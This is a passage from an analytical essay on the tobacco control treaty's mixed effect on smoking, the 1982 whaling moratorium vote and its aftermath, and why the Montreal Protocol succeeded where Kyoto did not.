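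Fooks, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?*, note that some countries have carried out the treaty much more fully than others. Article 5.3 is meant to remove one cause, the industry's political activity. In 2016 the treaty's secretariat still called the industry the most important barrier to implementation. The secretariat found no further progress since 2014 on seven of the 16 main articles, according to Arab News' *Inside Philip Morris’ campaign to subvert the global anti-smoking treaty*.

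Governments continue to add safeguards. GGTC (2025), a handbook on Article 5.3, collects policies they have formally adopted and practices they have reported. It also covers international bodies outside the treaty, such as the International Labour Organization and the Red Cross. But rules about contact with companies can't prevent politicians from finding the industry's arguments persuasive. *Looking back and planning ahead* reports that when New Zealand's coalition government repealed measures intended to nearly end smoking there, its members of parliament regularly used arguments that tobacco companies had made, intentionally or not.

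### Did people smoke less?

*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019), the best-known test of the treaty's overall effect, found none. It used estimates of cigarette consumption from 1970 to 2015 in 71 countries, which together accounted for over 95% of the world's cigarettes. Because almost every country joined the treaty, there was no good comparison group of non-members, so the study compared consumption after 2003 with what earlier data would have predicted.

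Their first method, interrupted time series analysis, looks for a break in a trend. Cigarette consumption per adult had been falling since about 1985, so a further fall after 2003 would prove nothing. The researchers therefore examined the change from one year to the next and asked whether it shifted when governments adopted the treaty. In simplified form, the model is

yearly change in cigarettes per adult = *a* + *b* × year + *c* × (1 if after 2003) + *d* × (years since 2003) + error.

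Here *b* is the trend before the treaty, *c* is a sudden shift in the yearly change and *d* is a gradual shift. If the treaty had made consumption fall faster, *c* or *d* should be negative. Worldwide, *b* was −1.67, so the yearly change was falling by 1.67 cigarettes each year. The estimate for *c* was +24.1 (95% confidence interval −1.0 to 49.1), and for *d* it was +1.7 (−3.2 to 6.7). Both estimates are positive, which would mean more smoking, but neither differs significantly from zero.

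In the second method, event modelling, the researchers worked out how each country's economy, political system, tobacco industry and human development had related to smoking before the treaty. They then forecast what consumption would have been afterwards if those relationships had stayed the same.

| Group | Break in the yearly change after 2003 | Consumption compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|
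| World | None that was significant | 150 more cigarettes per adult in 2008, within the margin of error |
| High-income countries | None that was significant | Over 1,000 fewer by 2013 |
| Low- and middle-income countries | Sudden upward shift of 32 cigarettes | Over 500 more by 2013 |
| Europe | Downward shift of 8.7 cigarettes, growing each year | Over 1,000 fewer |
| Asia | Sudden upward shift of 36 cigarettes | Over 500 more |

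Hoffman and colleagues got much the same results when they set the starting point at 1999, when negotiations began, or at the year the treaty became binding on each country. Leaving out China didn't change the global result either.

The finding is weaker than it sounds because the global forecast was imprecise. In 2008, actual consumption would have had to differ from the forecast by 364 cigarettes per adult to be significant at the 95% level. The treaty could therefore have prevented 200 cigarettes per adult a year, a large success, without the difference being statistically significant. The data also omit chewing tobacco, water pipes and loose tobacco, and they don't distinguish between one smoker quitting and several cutting down, although quitting does more for health.

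Shannon Gravely and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Public Health* in 2017 that smoking fell more in countries that had put more of the treaty's main measures fully into effect, such as high taxes, smoke-free public places and strong pack warnings. They compared the number of measures each country had fully implemented between 2008 and 2014 with the change in the share of adults who smoked between 2005 and 2015. The title of their article gives 126 countries, while *Impact assessment of the WHO FCTC over its first decade*, an account of the official review that used their analysis, counts 107 Parties.

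Later work supports the view that the measures are effective. In *The effects of tobacco control policies on global smoking prevalence*, Flor, Reitsma and colleagues (2021) estimated that there would have been about 100 million fewer smokers if 155 countries had adopted the strictest smoking bans, warnings and advertising bans in 2009 and raised the price of a pack to at least 7.73 international dollars, a unit adjusted for local prices.

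Both results can be right, because Gravely's team studied the policies while Hoffman's studied the decision to adopt a treaty that recommends them. The treaty reduces smoking only if countries adopt measures because of it and then enforce them. Hoffman and colleagues note that a third of the world's people were still not covered by any of WHO's six priority measures.

Strong tobacco laws can reduce smoking in the countries that adopt them without lowering the world total. Suppose that 30% of the world's adults live in countries that adopt strong laws, and that they each smoke 200 fewer cigarettes a year on average. The other 70% live in countries with weak laws and rising incomes, and they each smoke 100 more. Average consumption per adult worldwide then rises by 10 cigarettes a year. A study comparing countries would correctly find that strong laws go with less smoking, even though a study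 of the world total would also be right to find no decline.

Hoffman and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that companies may have responded to strict rules in rich countries by moving their marketing and lobbying to poorer ones, where rising incomes let more people afford cigarettes. If so, the treaty may have contributed to the increase in cigarette consumption in Asia. They also point out that the European Union required new members to adopt strict tobacco laws, so the decline in Europe can't all be attributed to the treaty.

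The evidence on the other side also has a weakness, because countries that adopt strong measures may be those where the public has already turned against smoking, and where smoking would have fallen somewhat without the new laws. *Tobacco control policies in the 21st century* describes research that found the measures effective mainly in countries that had started early. In those countries, each one-point rise in a score for the strength of tobacco policy was associated with a fall of 0.39 to 0.50 percentage points in daily smoking. Countries that began with weak policies and many smokers struggled to reduce smoking even as their scores improved.

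The main question is therefore whether the treaty led countries to act. Hiilamo and Glantz (2021), in *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures Specified in Framework Convention*, found that the longer a country had been a Party, the more likely it was to have smoking bans and pictorial warnings, even after accounting for its income and the capacity of its government. A country's action on tobacco taxes before ratification helped predict its action afterwards, as one would expect under a treaty that leaves taxes to each government.

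*Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention* (Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) credited the treaty with reducing smoking. The study covered 170 countries, excluding China, and compared the ten years after each one ratified with earlier trends in countries of similar income. It looked at smokers under 25, the age by which most people start, and at quitting between 45 and 59. These are a better test of the treaty than total cigarette sales, which mostly reflect the habits of people who were smoking long before 2003. But governments often ratify a treaty when they have already decided to act, and a comparison based on ratification dates can't fully separate the treaty's effect from the effect of that decision.

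The evidence suggests that the treaty helped some governments to adopt useful laws but had at most a modest effect on how many cigarettes the world smokes. Population growth also pushes up the number of smokers. *A cross-national analysis of demographic variation in daily smoking across 22 countries* reports that the share of people aged 15 and over who smoke fell from 27.8% in 1990 to 19.6% in 2019, while the number of smokers rose from 0.99 billion to 1.14 billion.

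### Profits, and the late arrival of substitutes

The tobacco industry has done well under the treaty. Arab News reports that global cigarette sales fell by only 1.9% over roughly the treaty's first decade in force, while an index of tobacco shares more than doubled in ten years, largely because companies raised their prices. Smokers who keep buying after a tax increase will often keep buying when the manufacturer also raises the price slightly.

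Cigarettes still attract investment. Japan Tobacco, which has about a fifth of the world market outside China, reported that its sales volume grew by 2% in 2025, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Japan Tobacco International*, a profile by University of Bath researchers. In 2024 Japan Tobacco bought Vector Group, an American company with cheap cigarette brands, to improve the return on its cigarette business. In September 2025, BAT and Philip Morris International announced plans to cooperate on making cigarettes in Europe, according to Tobacco Tactics' *British American Tobacco*.

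Products that many smokers would accept in place of cigarettes appeared only after the treaty was in force. Independent companies introduced e-cigarettes, which heat a nicotine liquid into a vapour, and these became popular from about 2007. The large tobacco companies then bought or developed their own. From around 2014 they also promoted a new generation of devices that heat tobacco without burning it, this time claiming that these were less harmful than cigarettes. They could be bolder than in the 1960s because they had less to lose by admitting that cigarettes kill.

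The new products have divided the treaty's supporters. Some want smokers to switch to them, arguing that most of the harm comes from burning tobacco. Others fear that they will addict young people and let the industry back into health policy. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How a Debate Over Vaping Might Derail the War on Tobacco* describes American anti-smoking groups fighting among themselves, sometimes bitterly.

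The dispute has continued around the treaty's meetings. In October 2018, while the Parties were meeting in Geneva, the organisation Knowledge-Action-Change launched a report in the city that favoured the new products and warned against regulating them too strictly. Tobacco Tactics' *Knowledge Action Change* traces the report's funding to the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which Philip Morris International funded. WHO had publicly refused to work with the foundation, and Corporate Accountability's *About our tobacco campaign* calls it a marketing ploy. The critics' suspicion is understandable after Project Cerberus, but the source of the money doesn't show whether vaping is safer than smoking.

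The large tobacco companies have kept selling cigarettes alongside e-cigarettes, although the ozone case might suggest that a company with a good substitute would campaign for a ban. DuPont earned little on CFCs and needed limits on them to sell its replacements. E-cigarettes sell without limits on cigarettes, and cigarettes remain too profitable for their makers to want a ban.

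## Why did the whaling states lose the 1982 vote, and did whaling stop?

Commercial whaling was already in steep decline when the IWC voted in July 1982 to set commercial catch limits at zero, whereas tobacco companies were rich and growing when governments adopted the FCTC. Whaling fleets had killed most of the valuable whales, vegetable oils had replaced whale oil, and Japan was the only large market left. Even so, the whaling states came within two votes of blocking the decision, and Norway, Iceland and Japan still hunt whales commercially.

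### Two votes short

The Seychelles' motion needed three-quarters of the votes cast in the Commission, excluding abstentions. It passed by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions, one vote more than the 24 it needed. Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union voted against. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982), the record of a congressional hearing held two months later, includes the roll call.

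| Scenario | For | Against | Share in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual vote | 25 | 7 | 78% | Passes |
| One supporter votes no instead | 24 | 8 | 75% | Passes |
| Two supporters vote no instead | 23 | 9 | 72% | Fails |
| Four supporters abstain | 21 | 7 | 75% | Passes |
| Two of the abstainers vote no | 25 | 9 | 74% | Fails |
| Countries that joined in 1980–82 don't vote | 12 | 7 | 63% | Fails |

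The motion needed a three-quarters majority, so each vote against it offset three in favor. Jamaica and Dominica belonged to the Commission but did not reach the meeting, and the motion would have failed if both had come and voted no. Craig Van Note, who spoke at the hearing for 15 conservation and animal welfare groups, said Japan had kept them away, in Jamaica's case by threatening to stop buying its coffee. If that is true, Japan gained little, because removing a supporter helped it only a third as much as adding an opponent would have.

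Van Note described similar pressure on Brazil, Switzerland and several other countries, but he was a campaigner and named few of his sources. The Swiss delegate said instead that he abstained because he feared for the Commission's future and doubted that the motion had the scientific basis the whaling convention requires.

According to the committee's staff, a consultant to the Japan Whaling Association sent a cable to St Lucia that apparently called two of its delegates "Libyan terrorists". The meeting stopped for about three hours until St Lucia's prime minister confirmed that the delegates represented his country.

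### Where the majority came from

In 1980, a proposal to ban the hunting of sperm whales failed with 14 votes in favor, 6 against and 4 abstentions, according to NZPA-Reuter's *I.W.C. rejects bid to ban sperm-whale hunt*. It would have passed if one opponent had supported it. The Animal Welfare Institute's *"No" says Canada to a whaling moratorium* (1980) blamed Canada, which had no whaling industry to protect.

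In 1982 the moratorium's opponents had seven votes, up from six two years earlier, but its supporters had 25, up from 14. Through the 1970s the Commission had about 20 members, of which eight to ten usually followed Japan. Then 18 countries joined between 1980 and 1982. Thirteen of them voted for the moratorium, three abstained, two were absent and none voted against. Japan's bloc had become a smaller share of the membership, and it had split. Spain and Chile had both committed to ending their whaling, and Spain voted for the moratorium while Chile abstained. If both had voted no, the result would have been 24 to 9, just short of the three-quarters majority required.

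Campaigners recruited some of the new members. In Earthjustice's *U.S. Whaling Commissioner Selling Out to Japan*, a writer who attended the 1982 meeting recalls that opponents of whaling won by demonstrating publicly and persuading countries without whalers to join. *Behind the Scenes*, a study of Greenpeace's part in the vote, argues that the experience shaped the group's later use of behind-the-scenes strategies. Neither source establishes who persuaded which governments, or whether anyone paid for their votes.

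Any government could join the Commission by notifying the United States, which holds the treaty. A country without whalers lost almost nothing by voting to end whaling. The whaling industry's blocking minority was therefore safe only while its opponents had little interest in recruiting new members.

The majority was also fragile. Several Latin American governments worried that the motion would weaken their control over resources within 200 miles of their coasts. During a short break before the vote, Mexico, Uruguay and Peru tried to agree on wording to protect those rights, but could not. The committee's staff thought that if they had succeeded, the motion would have either failed or exempted coastal whaling. Japan's commissioner could have backed such an exemption, sacrificing his country's Antarctic fleet to save its coastal whalers, but he chose not to.

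To get their majority, supporters gave the industry three years to wind down and let the whaling states raise the catch limits for the coming season. A preliminary committee had recommended a limit of 2,467 minke whales in the Southern Hemisphere, but the final limit was 7,072. Across all species, the limits were about 6,000 whales higher than the committee had recommended.

Spain could still catch up to 120 fin whales a year while it closed its industry. The other whaling states did not promise to accept the result.

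The motion was hard to reverse because it set a catch limit of zero for every stock. Opponents of whaling needed a three-quarters majority to pass it, and anyone who wanted to resume commercial whaling would need the same majority to set a different limit.

### How much of the industry was left?

Whalers killed an estimated 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, and nearly 70,000 a year in the 1960s, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). Fin and sperm whales made up more than half the total, by Humane Society International's figures. The fleets hunted the most valuable species until it became scarce, then moved on to the next.

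Van Note told Congress that whalers killed more than 15,000 blue whales a year in the 1930s. In the mid-1960s Japan still had seven factory ships and about 100 catcher boats, and it agreed to stop hunting blue whales only when its fleet could no longer find a single one. Norway, which had pioneered Antarctic whaling, had ten fleets there in the early 1950s and none by 1969. By 1982 Japan's Antarctic fleet had shrunk to one factory ship and four catchers.

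The allowed commercial catch fell 73%, from 45,673 whales under the limits set in 1973 to 12,371 under those set in 1982, according to a US Commerce Department table. The second figure includes 1,690 minke whales that Norway allowed itself after the Commission failed to agree on a limit.

Van Note valued Japan's whaling in 1981 at $44 million, before counting the subsidies that kept it going. Fewer than 400 people worked on the ships and even fewer on shore, but the industry claimed that 50,000 jobs depended on whaling. Van Note wanted the industry to look small, while the Japan Whaling Association wanted it to look large, much as the CFC industry had wanted to look large in 1975. But the fleet was so small by 1981 that 50,000 isn't a believable count of the whalers themselves.

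The industry had also lost the market for its main product, whale oil. Manufacturers had used it in margarine, cosmetics and lubricants, but vegetable oils became cheaper. Sperm whales yield a liquid wax instead, which makes an unusually good lubricant. Synthetic lubricants replaced most of it, and the seeds of jojoba, a desert shrub, contain a very similar wax. The United States had banned imports of whale products by 1972 and the European Common Market did the same in January 1982, so manufacturers in both markets were already managing without them.

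*Modern Whaling* (Davis, Gallman and Gleiter, 1997) describes an earlier decline in whaling, that of the American industry in the last three decades of the nineteenth century, when the market for oil was weak.

After whale oil lost its value, the industry survived by selling meat. Japanese companies could sell both oil and meat, so in the post-war years they earned about three times as much per whale as their competitors. By the 1970s, whalers in Iceland, Brazil, Peru and elsewhere were hunting mainly to supply Japan. Yet Van Note calculated that the average Japanese person ate just over half a pound of whale meat a year, compared with 11 pounds of beef and 75 pounds of fish.

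Whale products had substitutes, although beef is a poor one for a town whose identity and jobs depend on whaling. DuPont could hope to sell HFC-134a to its former CFC customers, but whaling companies had no stake in substitutes such as soya oil or synthetic lubricants. The substitutes therefore weakened the industry without giving any part of it a reason to support a ban, and no company appears in the hearing record as supporting one. Industry representatives on Japan's delegation left the hall during the roll call.

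### Did scarcity or regulation save the whales?

Schneider and Pearce (2005), in *Did regulation save the whales?*, suggest that economics did more than the moratorium to reduce whaling. They used an econometric analysis of twentieth-century catches to examine the effects of whale stocks, substitute products, environmentalism and incomes, and found that falling stocks and rising incomes mattered most. Fewer whales made each catch more expensive, and people bought less whale meat and oil as they became richer. On this account, regulation mostly came after catches had fallen.

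Scarcity raises costs in a simple way. If a catcher boat costs *w* dollars a day to run, and each day it finds a fraction *q* of a stock of *S* whales, then

cost per whale = *w* / (*q* × *S*).

Suppose a whaling boat costs $10,000 a day to run and catches one whale a day when there are 100,000 in its waters. When only 10,000 remain, it needs ten days to catch one, so each whale costs $100,000. If a whale sells for $40,000, hunting becomes unprofitable once the stock falls below 25,000.

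Scarcity can protect a species that whalers hunt alone, but it gives much less protection to a rare species that lives among common ones. A ship already at sea for fin whales will kill any blue whale it meets, because finding that whale cost nothing extra. Scarcity could therefore have ended large-scale whaling while leaving some species close to extinction.

The timing mostly supports Schneider and Pearce. Annual catches had fallen from nearly 70,000 to about 14,000 before the vote, so the moratorium can't explain most of the decline. But the Commission had been lowering its catch limits since the early 1970s, and some of those limits may have contributed to the decline.

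The congressional hearing contains evidence on both sides. In 1982 Spain was allowed 210 fin whales but found only 146 of legal size, so the shortage of whales limited its catch. Southern minke whales, by contrast, were still plentiful. According to Van Note, the Japanese and Soviet fleets each needed at least 3,000 of them to keep operating, and the preliminary committee's limit would have put at least one fleet out of business. This is presumably why Japan fought so hard over the limit.

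The market had shrunk whaling to a small industry well before 1982. The moratorium made more difference for minke whales, which the market would probably not have protected.

### The threat to Japan's fishing fleet

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union used their right to object to the moratorium, so it did not bind them. The Commission could not punish them, but the United States could, under two of its own laws.

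Two American laws apply when the Secretary of Commerce certifies that a country's fishing or whaling "diminishes the effectiveness" of an international conservation programme. The Pelly Amendment of 1971 allows the president to ban fish imports from that country. The Packwood-Magnuson Amendment of 1979 automatically cuts the country's allowance to fish within 200 miles of the American coast by at least half.

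Don Bonker, who chaired the hearing, said the United States imported $321 million worth of fish products from Japan in 1981. He valued the fish at stake in American waters at $425 million. Losing half of that would have cost Japan about $212 million in sales, almost five times what its whaling brought in. Iceland was even more exposed, because the United States bought a quarter or more of all its exports.

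The threat of sanctions had worked before. After Japan and the Soviet Union exceeded the 1974 limits on minke whales, President Ford warned them that he would ban imports of their fish, and they agreed to comply in future. After five countries objected to a ban on the "cold" harpoon, which does not explode and so kills slowly, congressmen asked John Byrne, the American commissioner, whether he would seek sanctions again. Byrne wanted to save sanctions, the country's strongest tool, for the moratorium itself.

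In November 1984 the two governments agreed that Japan would withdraw its objection and end commercial whaling by 1988, and that the United States would not certify Japan for the whales it caught until then. Conservation groups sued, arguing that the law required the Secretary to certify any country that exceeded the Commission's limits. Two lower courts agreed.

The Supreme Court reversed those rulings by five votes to four in June 1986, in *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society*. The majority held that the Secretary could judge for himself whether Japan's whaling undermined the Commission, and could prefer a promise to stop over immediate sanctions. Japan had agreed to withdraw its objection if the rulings were reversed. It did so in July 1986 and ended commercial whaling in stages by the spring of 1988.

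The conservation groups reasonably feared that a government that can choose whether to impose sanctions will find reasons not to. But if certification had been compulsory, Japan would have lost its fishing rights whatever it promised, so it would have had little reason to promise anything.

This leverage did not last, because American companies were taking over the fishing grounds off their own coast. By 1988 Japan had almost no allowance left to lose. When the United States certified Japan that year for a new whaling programme, President Reagan withheld what remained of its fishing rights but did not ban imports of its fish. No president has banned fish imports over whaling. The trade measures in the Montreal Protocol were written into the treaty and applied by all its members, whereas the pressure on Japan depended on one government and on how much fish it was willing to let Japan catch.

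### Permits, reservations and an exit

The new programme used Article VIII of the whaling convention, which lets any government issue permits to kill whales for research and decide how many. The Press' *Whaling ballot* (1988) reports that Japan first proposed to catch more than 800 minke whales, then reduced this to 300. Members passed a British resolution on the plan by 19 votes to 6, but such resolutions are not binding. By 2005 Japan had set itself a research quota of 935 whales, according to Animal People's *Japan still killing whales, but moratorium holds*, and the meat from its research catch went on sale.

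Australia challenged Japan's Antarctic programme at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that settles disputes between states. In March 2014 the court ruled by 12 votes to 4 that Japan's permits were not "for purposes of scientific research". The judges accepted that research could involve killing whales, but found that Japan had not shown why it needed to kill so many or seriously considered how far non-lethal methods could replace the killing. Japan cancelled those permits but began a new Antarctic programme in 2015, with a quota of 333 minke whales a year.

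Norway needed no such permits, because it had never withdrawn its objection. It paused commercial whaling in the late 1980s and resumed in 1993.

Iceland had voted against the moratorium but had not objected in time, so it was bound by the zero limit. It left the Commission in 1992 and later asked to rejoin with a reservation that would exempt it from the limit. The Independent reported that members refused at one meeting by 25 votes to 20. In 2002 they accepted a later request with 19 votes in favour. Greenpeace's *Iceland's membership of International Whaling Commission* attributes nine of those votes to countries that received fisheries aid from Japan, and warns that any member could now leave and rejoin without the rules it disliked.

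By then Japan had begun recruiting members of its own. In a statement on the news site Scoop, Greenpeace counted five countries voting with Japan in return for aid in 1993 and ten by 2001. Greenpeace opposes whaling, and Japan has denied buying votes. But the same statement quotes Lester Bird, then prime minister of Antigua and Barbuda, calling Japanese assistance the "quid pro quo" for his country's support. Asked about such a bargain in 2024, the country's whaling commissioner cited more than $200 million of Japanese support over two decades and said, "Is that wrong?", according to OceanCare's *NGOs appellieren an Tropenparadies Antigua und Barbuda*.

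Antigua and Barbuda, St Lucia and St Vincent all voted for the moratorium in 1982. None had a whaling fleet that depended on the outcome, so either side could win them over, and Japan was willing to spend more for longer. OceanCare reports that 68% of respondents to a survey for the Antigua and Barbuda Ocean Trust did not know that their government supported commercial whaling.

Japan's effort brought it a majority in 2006. Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission* reports that members voted 33 to 32 to declare the moratorium "no longer necessary". Lifting it would have taken 49 of those 65 votes. The Independent's *Japan buys votes to take control of whaling body* had pointed out before the meeting that a simple majority would let Japan change how the Commission worked but not end the ban.

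In September 2018, Japan proposed allowing some commercial whaling again and lost by 41 votes to 27, according to the Earth Island Institute. Japan left the Commission in mid-2019, gave up hunting in the Antarctic and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Until then, the moratorium had stopped Japan from openly hunting whales for profit for about 30 years.

### Did the ban go beyond the treaty?

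The whaling states argue that the Commission misused its powers. Its founding treaty is meant to make orderly whaling possible, and Article V requires its decisions to be based on scientific findings. At the 1982 meeting, Japan's commissioner said that no scientist had recommended a total moratorium that year. Norway's commissioner said that adopting one without scientific advice would be an "abdication" of responsibility.

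They also pointed to the bowhead whale, which indigenous people in Alaska hunt under the rules for subsistence whaling. Japan's commissioner said there were fewer than 4,000 bowheads and hundreds of thousands of minkes. He asked why the United States thought bowheads could recover while people hunted them but minkes could not.

Morishita's *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (2013) makes the fullest case for the whaling states. He argues that governments adopted a temporary measure and that its supporters later treated it as permanent. Britain told the Commission in 1981 that it wanted "a moratorium and not a permanent ban". In 1982 St Lucia and the Seychelles described the motion as a proposal about catch limits. Its text also called for a review by 1990.

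Morishita contrasts this with the whale sanctuary the Commission created around Antarctica in 1994. Its rules forbid commercial whaling there whatever the condition of the stocks. He reasons that members would not have needed this ban if the moratorium had already banned whaling permanently.

The supporters reply that the evidence in 1982 was unreliable. The Commission's scientists had found that errors in Peru's data made one stock look two to six times larger than it was, and the Seychelles delegate said some countries had withheld or falsified figures. The supporters argue that if scientists can't say how many whales there are, a limit of zero can be based on science, even if no scientist asked for it. The convention's preamble also mentions safeguarding whales for future generations, so conservation was one of the convention's purposes from the start.

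The wording of the moratorium also favours its supporters more than Morishita acknowledges. He reads it as requiring catch limits above zero, but the Commission promised only to "consider" them.

His argument about what governments said at the time is stronger. Several governments presented the moratorium as a pause while scientists counted the whales. Scientists have since found several hundred thousand Antarctic minke whales and worked out a cautious method for setting catch limits, but the Commission has never used it to allow commercial catches. Many members now oppose whaling because they think it is cruel or simply wrong, a reason the 1982 text did not give.

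In 2010 the Commission's leaders proposed a ten-year compromise in which the whaling states would accept much lower catches and the Commission would recognise their hunts. By Morishita's account, the proposal failed largely because Australia and campaign groups would not accept any recognition of commercial whaling. They rejected a plan that might have saved whales in the short run because they thought keeping the rule against commercial whaling would save more later.

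### Whaling in 2026

The latest figures are a small fraction of the about 14,000 whales that members could still catch in 1982. WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026) gives Norway's quota and the figures for Iceland and Japan. The Maritime Executive's *IWC Member States Block Plans to Restart Commercial Whaling* (2024) gives Norway's catch.

| Country | How it avoids the moratorium | Recent whaling |
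|---|---|---|
| Norway | Objection | 414 whales caught in 2024; quota of 1,400 minke whales |
| Iceland | Reservation | 80 fin whales killed so far in 2026 |
| Japan | Left the Commission in 2019 | Up to 412 whales authorised for 2026 |

Demand now limits the hunt at least as much as the rules do. WAMC reports that Japan ate around 200,000 tons of whale meat a year in the 1960s and eats roughly 5,000 now. Only 1 to 2% of Norwegians eat it regularly, and tourists eat most of what Iceland produces. The Japanese government helps keep its country's industry going with public money, and budgeted about 5.1 billion yen (then about $47 million) for whaling in 2019.

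Iceland hunted no whales in 2024 or 2025, partly because weak demand made whaling unprofitable. One of its two remaining whaling ships went out again in June 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest* (2026). Government scientists had advised a limit of 150 fin whales, 28% below their earlier advice.

The Commission still has a large majority against whaling. In 2024 it passed a resolution on commercial whaling by 37 votes to 12 (Environmental Investigation Agency, *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*). Norway was the only whaling country to vote against it, and Iceland abstained.

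But the three-quarters rule that protects the moratorium also stops its supporters from going further. At the Commission's 2026 meeting in Hobart, Australia, a proposal for a South Atlantic whale sanctuary fell four votes short, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*. Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay had first proposed it in the late 1990s. Some supporters, including Finland and Luxembourg, did not attend. Members did agree on a resolution about stranded whales and dolphins, which Defra's *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission* describes as a way to share evidence about pollution, fishing gear and collisions with ships.

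Rhein-Zeitung also reports that Iceland's government plans to introduce a bill in spring 2027 that could permanently end commercial whaling in its waters.

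## Do the same conditions explain the treaties that industry stopped?

The ozone, tobacco and whaling agreements all passed, so on their own they can't show why agreements pass. Treaties that failed may have had the same advantages. Suppose governments have tried 20 times to restrict a profitable product and succeeded four times, and that a substitute existed in three of the four successes and 13 of the 16 failures. Attempts with a substitute would then have succeeded 3 times in 16 (19%), and attempts without one once in 4 (25%). Someone who studied only the successes would find a substitute in most of them and could wrongly conclude that attempts with a substitute succeed more often.

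The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, a proposal to restrict trade in asbestos and the unfinished plastics treaty supply some of the missing comparison.

### Was the ozone treaty simply a better bargain?

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to cut their combined greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–12. Developing countries had no limits. The United States signed but never ratified. To take effect, the treaty needed 55 ratifications, including industrial countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The American share was about 36%, so without the United States, the treaty could not take effect unless Russia joined. Russia had a reason to join, because its limit equalled its 1990 emissions and an economic slump had already cut them by 30%, which left it with spare emission permits to sell. The treaty took effect in 2005, after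 Russia ratified it.

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein argues that the American government supported the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol mainly because of what each would do for Americans. He compares estimates from the time.

| Effect on the United States, in billions of dollars | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, all members comply | 3,575 | 21 | +3,554 |
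| Montreal, United States acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | +1,352 |
| Kyoto, all members comply | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto, United States acts alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The Montreal figures, in 1985 dollars, come from the EPA, and the Kyoto figures, in 1990 dollars, come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The EPA estimated that the United States would have gained about $65 for every dollar it spent on cutting CFCs, even if no other country had acted. But acting alone would mostly have delayed the damage. The EPA expected the ozone layer to lose 15.7% by 2050 without controls and 10.4% if only the United States made cuts. By 2100, it expected those losses to reach 50% and 49%, compared with 1.2% under the treaty. The United States therefore had good reason to cut CFCs even if it acted alone, but an even stronger reason to want other countries to join.

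The two halves of the table use different methods. The EPA counted skin cancers and cataracts as far ahead as 2165 and discounted future harm only lightly, which makes the benefits very large. Sunstein also gives a rough worldwide estimate, based on a Canadian study that stops at 2060, of about $1.1 trillion in benefits from the Montreal Protocol and $235 billion in costs. The EPA's estimate of the benefits to the United States alone is three times the worldwide figure. The worldwide ratio of 5 to 1 is probably a safer guide than the EPA's 170 to 1, and it still favours the treaty. In the cheapest case Nordhaus and Boyer considered for Kyoto, with worldwide trade in emission permits, the American cost falls to $91 billion, which is still more than seven times the benefit.

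Sunstein claims only that senators had a rough sense of the balance, not that they studied these tables. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 for strong action on CFCs. In 1997 it voted unanimously against any climate treaty that would harm the American economy or exempt developing countries from new commitments. Industry again supplied alarming cost estimates. A study it funded predicted that Kyoto would cost each household $2,700 a year, while an early Clinton administration analysis expected the average family's energy bill to rise by $70 to $110.

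In *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, Daniel Magraw, an American official for most of the 1990s, calls cost-benefit estimates for Kyoto too speculative to mean anything, because nobody could predict how far the climate would warm or put a price on much of the damage. From his own experience, he also doubts that such analysis did much to set American policy. He blames that policy on a Congress hostile to regulation, a Bush administration with ties to the oil industry, and a Senate that had largely stopped approving environmental treaties. He adds that no president ever sent Kyoto to the Senate for a vote.

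Magraw is persuasive about the numbers, but less so about the politics. Several of his reasons concern the Bush administration, which took office more than three years after the Senate's resolution. The influence of oil and coal also fits Sunstein's account, since those industries had reason to make the costs seem high. Magraw's best evidence is the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the Senate did not approve even though industry, environmental groups, the security establishment and presidents of both parties supported it. Industry support is therefore not always enough to get a treaty approved.

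The second reply accepts that perceived costs and benefits matter. In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Orszag and Dinan, who worked at the Congressional Budget Office, object that the damage figures hide the main reason for acting, which is the risk of catastrophe. The estimates put American losses from 2.5°C of warming at 0.45% of national income, but the underlying model gets that figure by turning a small chance of losing a quarter of world income into a modest but certain loss. A government that thought of emission cuts as insurance might pay much more for them. Orszag and Dinan also object to Sunstein's proposal to win China over with generous emission permits that it could sell, because every dollar China gained this way would make the treaty worse for the United States. The ozone fund had the same drawback, but the fund was small enough for donors to accept.

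### Causes, or signs of low cost?

Sunstein's account may complicate the lessons drawn from DuPont. If giving up a product is cheap, a government will tend to favour a ban, a substitute will probably exist, and a producer can afford to support the ban. These three conditions would then appear together even if the producer's support had no effect.

The explanation based on substitutes holds up fairly well against this objection. The EPA's $21 billion estimate was low because the agency expected CFC users to find substitutes, so low cost and available substitutes are partly the same condition. The cost also wasn't fixed before governments acted, since Dugoua found that the treaty prompted much of the research into substitutes.

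Industry's shift looks like a weaker cause. The American government began asking for international controls in 1983, over industry's objections and three years before DuPont changed its position. In 1987 it proposed a 95% cut while DuPont supported only a cap, so DuPont plainly didn't choose the American position. Inside the Reagan administration, the EPA wanted strong controls but the budget office did not. Sunstein reports that a study by the president's economic advisers settled the dispute by finding that the benefits of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the costs.

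Industry's support could still have mattered by signaling that the costs were bearable. Sunstein himself thinks the lack of serious industry opposition helped to persuade people that the ozone treaty would be cheap. On this view, companies that drop their opposition make agreement easier when a ban is affordable but governments are unsure that it is, and make little difference when a ban is expensive.

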